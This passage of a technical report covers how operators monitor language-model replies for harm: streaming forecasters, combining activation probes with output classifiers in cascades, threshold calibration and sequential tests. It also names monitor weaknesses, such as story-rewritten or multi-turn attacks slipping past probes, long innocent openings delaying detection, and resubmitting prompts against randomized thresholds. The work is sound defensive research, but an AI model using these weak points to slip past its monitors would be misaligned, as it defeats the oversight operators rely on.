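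They tested StreamGuard on the same 813 replies, counting a flag as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. Every reply in that test is harmful, so they measured false positives separately, on harmless replies that resemble harmful ones. The table compares 8-billion-parameter models. The last two rows use the highest or lowest of the 16 scores instead of the mean.

| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless replies flagged |
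|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, controversial counted as unsafe | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, mean | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

StreamGuard trained on the mean across continuations missed about 24 fewer harmful replies than Qwen3Guard-Stream, with almost the same false positive rate. The two monitors have different base models and training data, so forecasting may not explain the difference. In the cleaner comparison among StreamGuard's own versions, training on the worst continuation makes the monitor act earlier and flag more harmless replies.

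StreamGuard took 9.5 milliseconds per decision on an Nvidia H100, so it could keep up with replies from the hypothetical service, which takes 20 milliseconds to generate each token. Its training targets are attached to pieces of text instead of token positions, so developers can reuse them for models that tokenize text differently. A version built on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model missed 3.5% of the harmful replies and flagged 5.2% of the harmless ones.

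### Detection compared with forecasting

A detector checks whether the text so far violates the policy. For a safety property, an error-free detector would be sound in the formal sense.

A forecaster is unsound even if its probabilities are perfect. If it stops a reply when the chance of harm reaches 80%, one in five of the replies it stops at exactly that level would have stayed harmless. At StreamGuard's default threshold of 0.5, it would be one in two. The stopped prefixes still have acceptable continuations, so the correct verdict is "undecided". An operator could make the forecaster sound by rewriting the policy to forbid any prefix likely to lead to harm, but that policy would prohibit some harmless replies.

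The benefit of forecasting depends on how much harm the first few tokens can do. Suppose sentence 8 of the example reply ends by offering to show what a scam email looks like. A forecaster might stop the reply there, before any of the email appears. The detector with k = 3 lets six tokens through, which are of little use to a scammer. Six digits of an account number would do much more harm. But if the reply would have continued with an annotated example for staff training, the forecaster would have stopped a useful answer.

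Forecasts also depend on which models write the continuations. StreamGuard used continuations from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If the operator's own model would refuse where those models continue, the forecast overstates the risk. When Kavumba and colleagues used only the smaller Qwen2.5 model, the share of on-time flags fell from 92.6% to 85.9%.

A forecaster's false alarms are hard to count in production because nobody sees how a stopped reply would have ended. The operator can estimate them offline by letting the main model finish a sample of the stopped replies, several times each, and labelling the results. Alternatively, the operator can use a high forecast only to request a second check, rather than to stop the reply directly.

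## Combining the two monitors

A probe and an output monitor will sometimes disagree about an exchange, so the operator needs a rule that turns two scores into one decision. The system can flag an exchange if either monitor flags it, flag it only if both do, or average the two scores. It can also use a cascade, in which the probe screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to the output monitor.

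The examples below assume that the probe has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and that the output monitor has 95% recall and a 0.2% false positive rate. In the hypothetical service, the probe alone would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, and the output monitor alone would raise about 2,000.

### Flagging on either or on both

Assume first that the monitors' errors are independent, so a miss by the probe makes a miss by the output monitor no more likely.

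The "either" rule misses a harmful exchange only when both monitors miss it, which happens in 10% × 5% = 0.5% of cases, so its recall is 99.5%. Both monitors pass 99% × 99.8% = 98.8% of harmless exchanges, so the false positive rate is 1.2%.

The "both" rule catches 90% × 95% = 85.5% of harmful exchanges. It wrongly flags 1% × 0.2% = 0.002% of harmless ones, or about 20 a day.

Real monitors seldom err independently. If both learned from similar examples, an unusual attack may fool both, and a harmless question about toxins may alarm both. Whatever the overlap, the shares obey this equation:

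flagged by either = flagged by the probe + flagged by the output monitor − flagged by both

The equation applies separately to harmful and harmless exchanges. More overlap on harmful exchanges lowers the recall of "either" and raises the recall of "both" by the same amount. More overlap on harmless exchanges reduces false alarms for "either" and increases them for "both".

The individual rates also set limits on the combined rates. In the example, the recall of "either" must be between 95% and 100%, and the recall of "both" between 85% and 90%. The false positive rate of "both" can be from zero to 0.2%, so an operator who knows only the individual rates can predict only that there will be between zero and 2,000 false alarms a day.

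### A model with correlated scores

Narrowing these ranges requires assumptions about the scores. Suppose each monitor's scores are normally distributed, with the same standard deviation on harmless and harmful exchanges but a higher mean on harmful ones. The stated rates then imply that the two means are 3.6 standard deviations apart for the probe and 4.5 for the output monitor. Suppose also that the correlation between the two monitors' scores is either 0 or 0.5 within the harmless exchanges and within the harmful ones.

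In the table, "average" is the mean of the two scores after scaling them to the same spread, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.2%. Both cascades escalate the 5% of harmless exchanges with the highest probe scores, along with any harmful exchange that scores at least as high.

| Rule | Recall, correlation 0 | False positive rate, correlation 0 | Recall, correlation 0.5 | False positive rate, correlation 0.5 |
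|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 99.5% | 1.2% | 98.1% | 1.2% |
| Both | 85.5% | 0.002% | 86.9% | 0.04% |
| Average | 99.8% | 0.2% | 96.5% | 0.2% |
| Cascade, output monitor decides | 92.6% | 0.01% | 93.2% | 0.09% |
| Cascade, average decides | 97.4% | 0.16% | 95.6% | 0.2% |

Correlation most affects the false alarms of "both", raising them from about 20 a day to about 400. Multiplying the two false positive rates would therefore underestimate them by a factor of 20.

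It also removes most of the benefit of averaging. With a correlation of 0.5, the average catches 96.5% of harmful exchanges, compared with 95% for the output monitor alone at the same false positive rate. Above a correlation of about 0.62, the equal average would do worse than the output monitor alone.

Even so, averaging catches more than the two simpler rules at the same false positive rate. With a correlation of 0.5, it catches 99.2% instead of 98.1% at the false positive rate of "either", and 91% instead of 87% at that of "both". "Either" and "both" depend only on whether each score is over a threshold, so they treat a score just over the threshold the same as an extreme one.

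### The ceiling on a cascade's recall

If the output monitor decides every escalated case and neither threshold changes, a cascade makes the same decisions as "both" but doesn't run the output monitor on exchanges that the probe has passed. The advantage in recall comes from lowering the probe's threshold, which is practical because a flag from the probe now leads to some extra computation instead of a refusal. In the example, raising the probe's false positive rate from 1% to 5% increases its recall from 90% to 97.5%.

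The cascade cannot do better than that 97.5%. To catch a harmful exchange it has to escalate it and then flag it, so

recall = P(escalated) × P(flagged, given escalated)

where both probabilities refer to harmful exchanges. The second factor is at most 1, so recall is at most the share of harmful exchanges that the probe escalates. Replacing the output monitor with a perfect one would still leave two or three of the day's 100 harmful exchanges undetected.

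The probe can escalate at any token during a reply. Its recall here is the share of harmful exchanges in which the running score crosses the threshold at any point, although a late escalation may not prevent much harm.

### The best possible rule

Any rule for combining the monitors specifies which pairs of scores to flag. Suppose one pair, say a high probe score with a middling output score, occurs in 2% of harmful exchanges and 0.01% of harmless ones. Another pair occurs in 5% of harmful exchanges and 0.1% of harmless ones. Flagging the second pair catches more harmful exchanges, but flagging the first catches four times as many per false alarm. An operator with a fixed limit on false alarms should therefore flag the first pair before the second.

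The quantity that ranks the pairs is the likelihood ratio:

Λ(s₁, s₂) = p(s₁, s₂ | harmful) / p(s₁, s₂ | harmless)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two scores, and p is how common the pair is within each group. The ratios in the example are 200 and 50. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that flagging every pair with a ratio above some cutoff gives the highest recall of any rule with the same false positive rate.

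A different rule with the same false positive rate must pass some exchanges that the ratio rule flags, and flag others that the ratio rule passes. These two groups contain equal shares of the harmless exchanges. But every exchange in the first group has a ratio above the cutoff, and every exchange in the second has a ratio at or below it. The different rule therefore loses at least as much recall on the first group as it gains on the second.

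This result also explains when averaging works well. If a monitor's probabilities are accurate, its logit equals the logarithm of its likelihood ratio plus a constant. If the monitors' scores are also independent within each group, the joint ratio is the product of the two monitors' ratios, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Adding the two logits, or averaging them with equal weights, is then the best possible rule.

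When the two monitors' scores are correlated, a plain sum counts the shared evidence twice. In the bell-curve example with a correlation of 0.5, the best weights are about one third for the probe and two thirds for the output monitor. Using these weights raises recall from 96.5% to 97.2%.

In practice, nobody knows the joint distribution of the scores on harmful exchanges. Estimating it takes many labelled attacks, and attackers change their methods, so a rule fitted closely to last month's attacks may do badly on the next ones. A weighted average is harder to overfit because it has only one weight to fit. McKenzie and colleagues describe a framework by Hua and colleagues (2025) that applies the Neyman–Pearson result to several monitors under a fixed budget.

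### Exact monitors can be filtered without loss

A cascade of exact monitors need not lose accuracy. For example, a rule might forbid replies from containing a customer's ten-digit account number, written in digits. A fast program counts the digits in the finished reply. If there are fewer than ten, the reply cannot contain an account number, so the program returns "satisfied". Otherwise it returns "undecided", and a slower program compares the digits with the bank's records. Together they give the same verdict on every reply as the slower program would alone.

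*Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues, 2024) uses the same arrangement for systems such as drone swarms. The drones' clocks disagree slightly, so the order of some events is uncertain. An exact monitor has to check every order that the clocks allow. The approximate monitor checks a larger set that is easier to handle but includes some impossible orders. If every order in the larger set satisfies the rule, or every one violates it, the same is true of every possible order. If the results are mixed, the approximate monitor returns "undecided" and the exact monitor runs.

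Keeping every verdict correct limited the savings. In tests on randomly generated traces, the approximate monitor was thousands of times faster than the exact one, but Bonakdarpour and colleagues estimate that the combination reduced total running time by only 21%. The approximate monitor was undecided on a third of the traces, and those traces accounted for 79% of the exact monitor's running time.

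A low probe score means only that the exchange resembles harmless training examples, which some harmful exchanges also do. When the probe wrongly passes a harmful exchange, the output monitor never reads it, so no later stage can correct the mistake. The operator is also unlikely to notice. If the probe misses 2.5 harmful exchanges a day and the operator checks a random 1% of what it passes, the sample will include one of them about every 40 days. In return, the operator gets a filter that needs much less compute and can settle about 95% of traffic without the output monitor.

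### Do the two monitors make different mistakes?

The benefit of combining monitors depends on how much their errors overlap. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on their collection of jailbreak attempts using the Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two classifiers rank the same exchanges. Their probe correlated less with a small classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 than that classifier did with another about a third its size. All three had learned from the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from the probe's access to activations. Because the measurement covers only attacks, it does not show how often the monitors share false alarms.

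Averaging the logits of the probe and the small classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, at the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations. Averaging the two text classifiers helped only modestly and took more compute. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the test data, which favours the combinations, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the small classifier.

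In Kramár and colleagues' tests on cyberattack prompts, the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash also had different weaknesses.

| Test prompts | Error measured | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks using published jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Harmless short questions about security | Flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
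| Harmless security conversations over several turns | Flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The probe did better on published jailbreaks and on harmless questions about security, while Flash did better on attacks with a less obvious purpose. These averages suggest that each could correct some of the other's errors, but they do not show how often both failed on the same prompt.

### Two thresholds

In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the probe classifies a prompt as harmless if its score is at or below a lower threshold, and as an attack if its score is at or above an upper one. Flash decides the cases in between. This resembles a monitor with three verdicts, except that the probe's "harmless" and "attack" can both be wrong. The ceiling on recall still applies, and the lower threshold sets it.

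To find good thresholds, the researchers start by assuming that every prompt goes to Flash, then hand prompts back to the probe from the two ends of its score range. At each step, they choose the end where the probe adds less error per Flash call saved. Handing a prompt back can reduce the error when the probe is right and Flash is wrong.

Error was lowest when the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, according to the main results, although an appendix gives the share as about 3%. This cascade had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, and sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost.

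The confidence intervals for most of these settings overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. The researchers also drew the curve by trying thresholds on the test data, which probably makes the cascade look slightly better than it is. The evidence is stronger for the reduction in calls to Flash than for the improvement in accuracy.

A cascade could also pick at random between two pairs of thresholds to hit an exact budget, though the setting with the lowest error never requires randomness. Kramár and colleagues advise against picking at random for misuse monitoring because an attacker could resubmit a prompt until it got the more lenient pair.

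### Which cases to escalate

McKenzie and colleagues instead ranked conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the median to a language model, and averaged its score with the probe's. The other conversations kept their probe scores. The researchers also tried escalating the conversations with the highest or lowest scores, and replacing the probe's score with the language model's, but escalating those near the median and averaging the scores gave the most consistent results.

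The measure of performance was how often a random high-stakes conversation scored above a random low-stakes one. Using a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 40% of conversations, combined with the probe, worked as well as using it on all of them without the probe. Even a fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, which did worse than the probe alone, improved the results when added to the probe. But adding a Gemma 3 1B that was prompted but not fine-tuned made the results much worse, so a weak second monitor can do harm. The probe did not improve the peak performance of the strongest language model, Llama 3.3 70B, but the cascade got similar results with much less computation.

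Escalating around the median made sense in the test because half of the conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the two groups. In the invented service, only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, so almost all the harmful exchanges should score far above the 5% nearest the median. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using this rule in deployment. A service in which harm is rare should escalate the exchanges with the highest scores.

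### Cascades in service

Anthropic's first cascade used two text classifiers. The smaller one read everything and passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. Its threshold was low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. Attackers found 5 serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, compared with 2 in 226,000 for a system that ran a single exchange classifier on everything. The rates are almost the same, so the smaller classifier caused no measurable loss of security, though with so few vulnerabilities a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed. An attack counted as serious only if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

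The production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe replaces the smaller classifier with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe reads every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For these exchanges, the final score is

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Suppose the system refuses when z is above 0, and the probe's logit is 3. A classifier logit of −2 gives a z of 0.75, so the system refuses even though the classifier rates the exchange as probably harmless. The classifier's logit would have to fall below about −3.7 for the reply to continue. The weights do not show which monitor has more influence in general, because one monitor's logits may vary more widely than the other's.

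In the invented service, this system would escalate 55,000 exchanges a day, and fewer than one in 100 of those would be refused. Its refusal rate was 0.05%, compared with 0.036% for the cascade with two text classifiers. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier cascade's rate, they would have found an average of 1.7 in that many attempts, which is too close to one to establish that the production system is harder to break. The result suggests that a probe can replace the small text classifier without a large loss of protection.

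OpenAI has used a topic filter as the first stage instead. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, its 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 describe a fast classifier that checks whether an exchange concerns a dangerous subject such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute to examine the exchanges the first one flags. The topic filter doesn't have to recognise malice, but it escalates every ordinary biology question and is vulnerable to attacks that disguise the subject.

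Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents the two as configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the card, describes these safeguards as classifiers on top of the shared model. Anthropic says its classifiers block some harmless requests close to the boundary as a safety margin, and that it made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. An operator can widen the margin under any combination rule by lowering the final threshold. But in a cascade, this doesn't affect exchanges that the probe never escalates, so a wider margin may also require a lower escalation threshold.

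### A recommended combination

For an operator that runs its own model and cannot afford to run a large classifier on all traffic, the best-supported choice is a cascade in which a weighted average of the two monitors' probabilities decides the escalated cases. The operator should first set the probe's threshold low enough to escalate nearly all of a varied set of attacks, then check how much harmless traffic it escalates. The weights can start equal if both monitors' probabilities are reasonably accurate, and should change only if fresh labelled data show a clear gain.

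Other combinations are better under certain conditions:

- If the budget allows the output monitor to read everything, averaging on all traffic avoids the ceiling on recall. In the correlated example, this gains about one percentage point.
- If attackers learn to keep the probe's score low, "either" is safer, because they then have to defeat the output monitor as well. In a cascade, defeating the probe is enough. McKenzie and colleagues note that linear probes are vulnerable to targeted attacks, though these often require access to the model's internals. The operator would have to run both monitors on everything and raise their thresholds to keep false alarms down.
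- If the monitors enforce different policies, such as one on weapons and one on private data, "either" is the natural rule. An average would let a low score on one policy cancel a violation of the other.
- If a flag leads to something more serious than a refusal, such as suspending an account, "both" gives more protection against mistakes. The operator should measure the shared false alarms directly instead of multiplying the two rates.
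- If labelled data show that the probe's highest scores are almost always right, a second, upper threshold lets it stop a reply without waiting for the output monitor.
- If the two monitors' scores are highly correlated and the output monitor is clearly better, the probe should only choose which cases to escalate, and the output monitor should decide them alone.

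## Setting thresholds and stating what is guaranteed

A learned monitor produces a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the monitor acts. No threshold can guarantee that the monitor will raise no false alarms and miss nothing, but the operator can put upper bounds on both kinds of error. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) count an exchange as flagged if the monitor raises an alarm at any point while the model writes, so each bound covers the whole exchange.

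A monitor's false positive and false negative rates both depend on the traffic it sees. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.05% of everyday chat may wrongly flag far more questions from microbiologists. Any stated bound must therefore specify the traffic it applies to, for example "below 0.05% on harmless exchanges like those from October". A formal soundness guarantee needs no such qualification because it covers every trace.

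### Errors add up over tokens

A monitor that gives a verdict at every token has 500 chances to raise a false alarm during a 500-token reply. If the chance at each token is one in a million, the chance of at least one false alarm in the reply is at most

500 × 0.000001 = 0.0005 = 0.05%

Adding each token's chance of a false alarm counts a reply with two false alarms twice, so the sum can be higher than the reply's true chance of a false alarm but never lower, whether or not the tokens are independent. If they are independent, the true chance is 0.04999%, very close to the sum. If false alarms always came together, with every token of an affected reply triggering one, the chance would be only 0.0001%.

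*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives general bounds. If a monitor has n chances to raise a false alarm, with probability p at each, the probability of at least one false alarm is between p and np, and never exceeds 1. This range is wide, so the rate per token is a poor guide to the rate per reply. The same bounds apply across exchanges. A customer who has 20 harmless exchanges, each with a 0.05% risk of a mistaken refusal, has up to a 1% risk of at least one.

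A rate of one in a million is also hard to verify. Doing so would take about 3 million independent tokens without a false alarm, and tokens from the same reply are not independent. It is easier to record the highest score in each complete reply and set the threshold on those values. The resulting false-alarm rate is per reply, so it already accounts for the chance of an error at any token.

### How many flags are correct

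The next table assumes that the monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges in the invented service each day.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

Better recall would barely change the share of flags that are correct. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise it from 15% to 17%. The number of harmful exchanges matters far more. With 10 a day instead of 100, only 2% of flags would be correct, and with 1,000 a day, 64% would be.

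For this reason, results from services where harm is common can be misleading. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested a small classifier on emails, with spam and phishing making up 2% of the simulated traffic. The classifier caught 99.5% of the spam and phishing at a false positive rate of 0.6%, and 78% of its flags were correct. With the same error rates in the invented service, under 2% of its flags would be correct.

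One way to choose a threshold is to weight each type of error and minimise the weighted total. Kramár and colleagues did this on validation data, weighting the false alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate. But harmless exchanges far outnumber harmful ones, so equal changes in the two rates involve very different numbers of exchanges. In the invented service, 0.1 percentage points of false alarms is 1,000 exchanges, while one percentage point of misses is a single exchange, so an operator using the same weights would accept up to 1,000 false alarms to catch one more harmful exchange. That may be reasonable for nerve agents but not for rude jokes, so operators should weigh the errors in exchanges per day.

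The alternative is to fix a limit on false alarms and then catch as much as possible within it. This needs a reliable way to turn the limit into a threshold.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from harmless examples alone. The operator first finishes training the monitor, then runs it on n harmless exchanges that played no part in the training and records the highest score in each. A new exchange with highest score s gets the value

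p = (1 + number of recorded scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

The monitor flags an exchange if its p-value is at most α, the chosen limit on the false alarm rate. The p-value measures how unusual the score would be for a harmless exchange, not the probability that the exchange is harmful.

Suppose α is 0.05% and n is 1,999. The smallest possible p is 1/2,000, which equals α, so the monitor flags an exchange only if it outscores all 1,999 examples. If the new exchange is harmless and comes from the same source as the examples, each of the 2,000 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. Ties can only lower it. This result holds regardless of how good the monitor is or how its scores are distributed, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 2,000 exchanges is equally likely.

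This 0.05% is an average over all possible calibration sets. If the scores have no ties, a threshold set from 1,999 examples has a true false positive rate above 0.05% about 37% of the time, and above 0.1% about 14% of the time. Schirmer and colleagues therefore distinguish control on average from control with high probability, in which the operator also limits the chance that the true rate exceeds the target. The stronger guarantee requires more data or a stricter threshold.

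Conformal calibration kept false alarms within the 1% limit in Bista and colleagues' main test, which used 2,000 legitimate emails, but it lowered recall. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, an ordinary threshold chosen on validation data gave a false positive rate of 4.0% and a recall of 93.8%, while the conformal threshold gave 0.8% and 87.5%. With GPT-4o, recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. These models returned only 10 or 11 different scores, so many emails shared each score, and a threshold could only include or exclude all of them together. Averaging three randomised GPT-4o runs produced finer scores and raised recall to 73.2%. An operator who prompts a language model for a probability should check how many distinct values it returns before setting a strict limit.

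Schirmer and colleagues applied both kinds of control to running text, with one threshold for the whole sequence. They calibrated on whether a sequence triggered any alarm, which accounts for false alarms accumulating over steps. False alarms stayed within the limits, but recall depended on the classifier. It was close to 100% on FineHarm, with a monitor trained on that dataset, and below 80% on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. Their mathematics tests used limits of 5% to 50%, and even 5% would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day in the hypothetical service.

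A monitor that usually scores harmful runs above harmless ones can still miss too many harmful runs when the false-alarm limit is strict. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would carry out a planted instruction. Given one harmful and one harmless run, the probe scored the harmful run higher 92% of the time. At the threshold calibrated for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 harmful cases.

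### How much data a claim needs

Suppose an operator runs a monitor on 6,000 harmless exchanges and it flags none. The false positive rate need not be zero. If it were 0.05%, the chance of seeing no flags would be

(1 − 0.0005)^6,000 ≈ 5%

So this result supports the claim "below 0.05%" at 95% confidence, and nothing stronger. The smallest sample that can support a claim of "below α" is

n = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

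rounded up, where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. Both *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* and Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use this formula. The table sets δ to 5%.

| Claim about the false positive rate | Harmless exchanges needed, with none flagged |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.05% | 5,990 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

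The same numbers apply when the operator sets the threshold at the highest score in the sample. That threshold is strict, but a larger sample of harmless exchanges allows a lower threshold, and so higher recall, for the same claim. A sample of about 9,500 exchanges can contain one flag and still support the claim "below 0.05%", and a sample of about 34,000 can contain ten.

The exchanges have to be independent, because 6,000 exchanges from 300 users carry less information than one exchange from each of 6,000 users. In one experiment with a browser agent, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23 independent groups of harmless tasks. Even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate needs 29, so the study set no threshold and reported no detection rate.

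The examples must also be harmless, and checking 6,000 by hand takes a lot of work. In the invented service, a random sample of that size contains 0.6 harmful exchanges on average, so an operator could start from unlabelled traffic and inspect only the few highest-scoring exchanges. Leaving a harmful one in would raise the threshold and reduce recall. Discarding every suspicious exchange would be worse for the guarantee, because it would also remove difficult but harmless requests from the sample. Bista and colleagues warn of a similar bias, since emails that staff have confirmed as legitimate are not a random sample of legitimate email.

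A bound on misses works the same way, but uses harmful examples instead of harmless ones. As few as 29 examples are enough to claim recall above 90% at 95% confidence, if the monitor catches all of them. The claim covers only attacks drawn from the same source as those examples.

### Sequential tests

A single threshold on the current score ignores how evidence builds up. Three fairly suspicious sentences may be more telling than one very suspicious sentence. A sequential test combines them by multiplying likelihood ratios as the text arrives:

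M = [P(x₁ | harmful) / P(x₁ | harmless)] × [P(x₂ | harmful) / P(x₂ | harmless)] × …

Here x₁ is what the monitor observes in the first sentence, x₂ in the second, and so on. If the sentences are not independent, each probability has to be conditional on the earlier observations. The monitor stops the reply when M reaches 1/α, which is 2,000 for α = 0.0005.

Suppose a classifier flags 60% of the sentences in harmful replies and 2% of those in harmless ones, each independently. A flagged sentence multiplies M by 0.6/0.02 = 30, and an unflagged sentence multiplies it by 0.4/0.98 = 0.41. Two flagged sentences in a row bring M to 900, and a third brings it to 27,000, which stops the reply.

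Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the false alarms. For a harmless reply,

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

The reason is easier to see as a bet in which a gambler starts with £1 and multiplies it by each ratio. In a harmless reply, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 30 + 0.98 × 0.41, which comes to 1, so every bet is fair. If the gambler stops on reaching £2,000, the expected holding is still at most £1, so the chance of reaching £2,000 is at most 1 in 2,000. This bound holds however long the reply is and however often the monitor checks it.

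If the length is limited, the bound can be loose. In the example, a harmless reply of 25 sentences has only about a 0.01% chance of reaching 2,000. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how setting a maximum length in advance can allow a lower threshold with the same guarantee.

The test also gives an estimate of the delay. Each harmful sentence adds some amount to the logarithm of M, and the logarithm has to reach ln(1/α), so

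sentences needed ≈ ln(1/α) / average evidence per sentence

For α = 0.0005, ln(1/α) is 7.6. In the example, the average evidence is 0.6 × ln 30 + 0.4 × ln 0.41, or about 1.7. The table assumes 20-token sentences in the invented service.

| Evidence per harmful sentence | Sentences needed | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.2 | 304 | 6.1 s |
| 1.0 | 7.6 | 152 | 3.0 s |
| 1.7 (the example) | 4.5 | 90 | 1.8 s |
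| 3.0 | 2.5 | 51 | 1.0 s |

The true delay is usually a little longer because M tends to overshoot the threshold. Doubling α to 0.001 would double the permitted false alarms but shorten the delay by only 9%. Using a classifier that separates sentences better shortens the delay much more.

### When the harm starts late

The estimate assumes the reply is harmful from its first sentence. Eight ordinary sentences at the start would shrink M to about 0.0008, and the monitor would need about 8.8 harmful sentences instead of 4.5. An attacker could exploit this by asking for a long, innocent introduction.

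The usual remedy is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which adds up the logarithms of the ratios but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, so a harmless opening can't offset later evidence of harm. *SafeDream* (2026) uses a CUSUM across the turns of a conversation to detect attacks that escalate gradually. Li and colleagues' rule of stopping after k high-scoring tokens is a cruder version that counts evidence of harm but never lowers the count.

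A CUSUM that resets to zero is no longer a fair bet, so Ville's inequality does not apply with the threshold 1/α. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about its own detector and concludes that its false alarms have to be measured. An operator can record the highest CUSUM value in each of several thousand harmless replies and use those values to set the threshold.

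Another remedy keeps the inequality but has the monitor run 25 tests, one starting at each sentence, and stop when their average reaches 2,000. Each test has a value of 1 until it starts, so the average is still a fair bet. To raise the average to 2,000 by itself, the test that starts with the harm has to reach about 50,000, which takes about 6.4 sentences in the example.

Learning how to accumulate evidence can also shorten the detection delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compared ways to detect when a model starts hallucinating. At the same false alarm rate, a learned version of CUSUM detected the onset after 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it caught, while a linear score on each token took 31.

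### Sequential tests on language models

Nobody knows the true likelihood ratios for a language model's output, so a monitor has to estimate them, and estimated ratios can break the bound. Sadhuka and colleagues train a classifier for each step of an agent's run to predict success from the scores so far, then convert its prediction into an estimated ratio. To account for estimation error, they set the threshold from the highest ratio in each successful run of a separate calibration set instead of using 1/α.

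In tests on a question-answering dataset with a false alarm limit of 40%, E-valuator caught 78% of the runs that ended in wrong answers and wrongly flagged 31% of those that ended in right answers. A single threshold on the raw scores, calibrated in the same way, caught 36% and wrongly flagged 12%. E-valuator also stopped failing runs sooner.

Schirmer and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they compared E-valuator with their own single threshold. The two had similar recall on mathematics problems, and the single threshold raised alarms earlier. A version of E-valuator that used 1/α directly exceeded the false alarm limit in some tests, which is expected when the ratios are estimated. Part of the disagreement may come from how they measured delay. They averaged it over the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases, but late, has a longer average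 delay.

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a betting test to decide when to stop a coding agent. The monitor learns simple rules, such as "the agent repeats an action and the tool fails", and bets on how often they apply. It saved 34% of the tokens but stopped 13.6% of the runs that needed no intervention. That error rate might be tolerable for saving computation, but it is far too high for refusing customers.

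None of these experiments comes near a limit of 0.05%. A single calibrated threshold is the better starting point because it needs no model of the ratios. A sequential test is worth adding if it catches more on the operator's own data at the same measured false positive rate.

### Monitors that estimate a number

Calibration gives bounds that hold on average over some traffic. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) studies approximate monitors with guarantees that hold on every trace. These monitors estimate a quantity instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, and they can use less memory if their estimates are less precise.

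Suppose the bank wants to know the longest time, counted in events, that any request has waited for an answer. An exact monitor needs two counters, one for the current wait and one for the longest so far. Henzinger and Saraç show that it needs four if the bank wants separate figures for card and loan requests. A monitor with three counters can store the longest wait for each kind and use the third counter for the current wait, giving priority to card requests when both kinds are open, but it may then underestimate the longest wait for a loan request. A monitor with two counters can still give one lower bound that applies to both kinds.

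The three-counter monitor can underestimate the longest loan wait but never overestimates it. If it reports a wait of 12 events, some loan request waited at least that long, so an alarm for breaking a 10-event limit is correct. If it reports 8, the bank may still have broken the limit. Saving memory therefore makes the monitor miss some violations but does not cause false alarms, whereas a smaller classifier may both miss violations and raise false alarms.

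A one-sided guarantee is of little use without precision, because a monitor that always reports zero also never overestimates a wait. Henzinger and Saraç therefore compare monitors by how close they come to the true value, and prove that for some quantities every additional counter improves the estimate. A few counters add almost no overhead for the 116 replies in progress in the invented service. The trade-off between precision and overhead matters more for a monitor that follows millions of accounts for months.

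Some monitored quantities can only rise, such as the longest wait so far. Once such a quantity passes its limit, it stays above it, so the verdict is final. A verdict based on a quantity that can fall again, such as the average wait, is provisional.

### When the traffic changes

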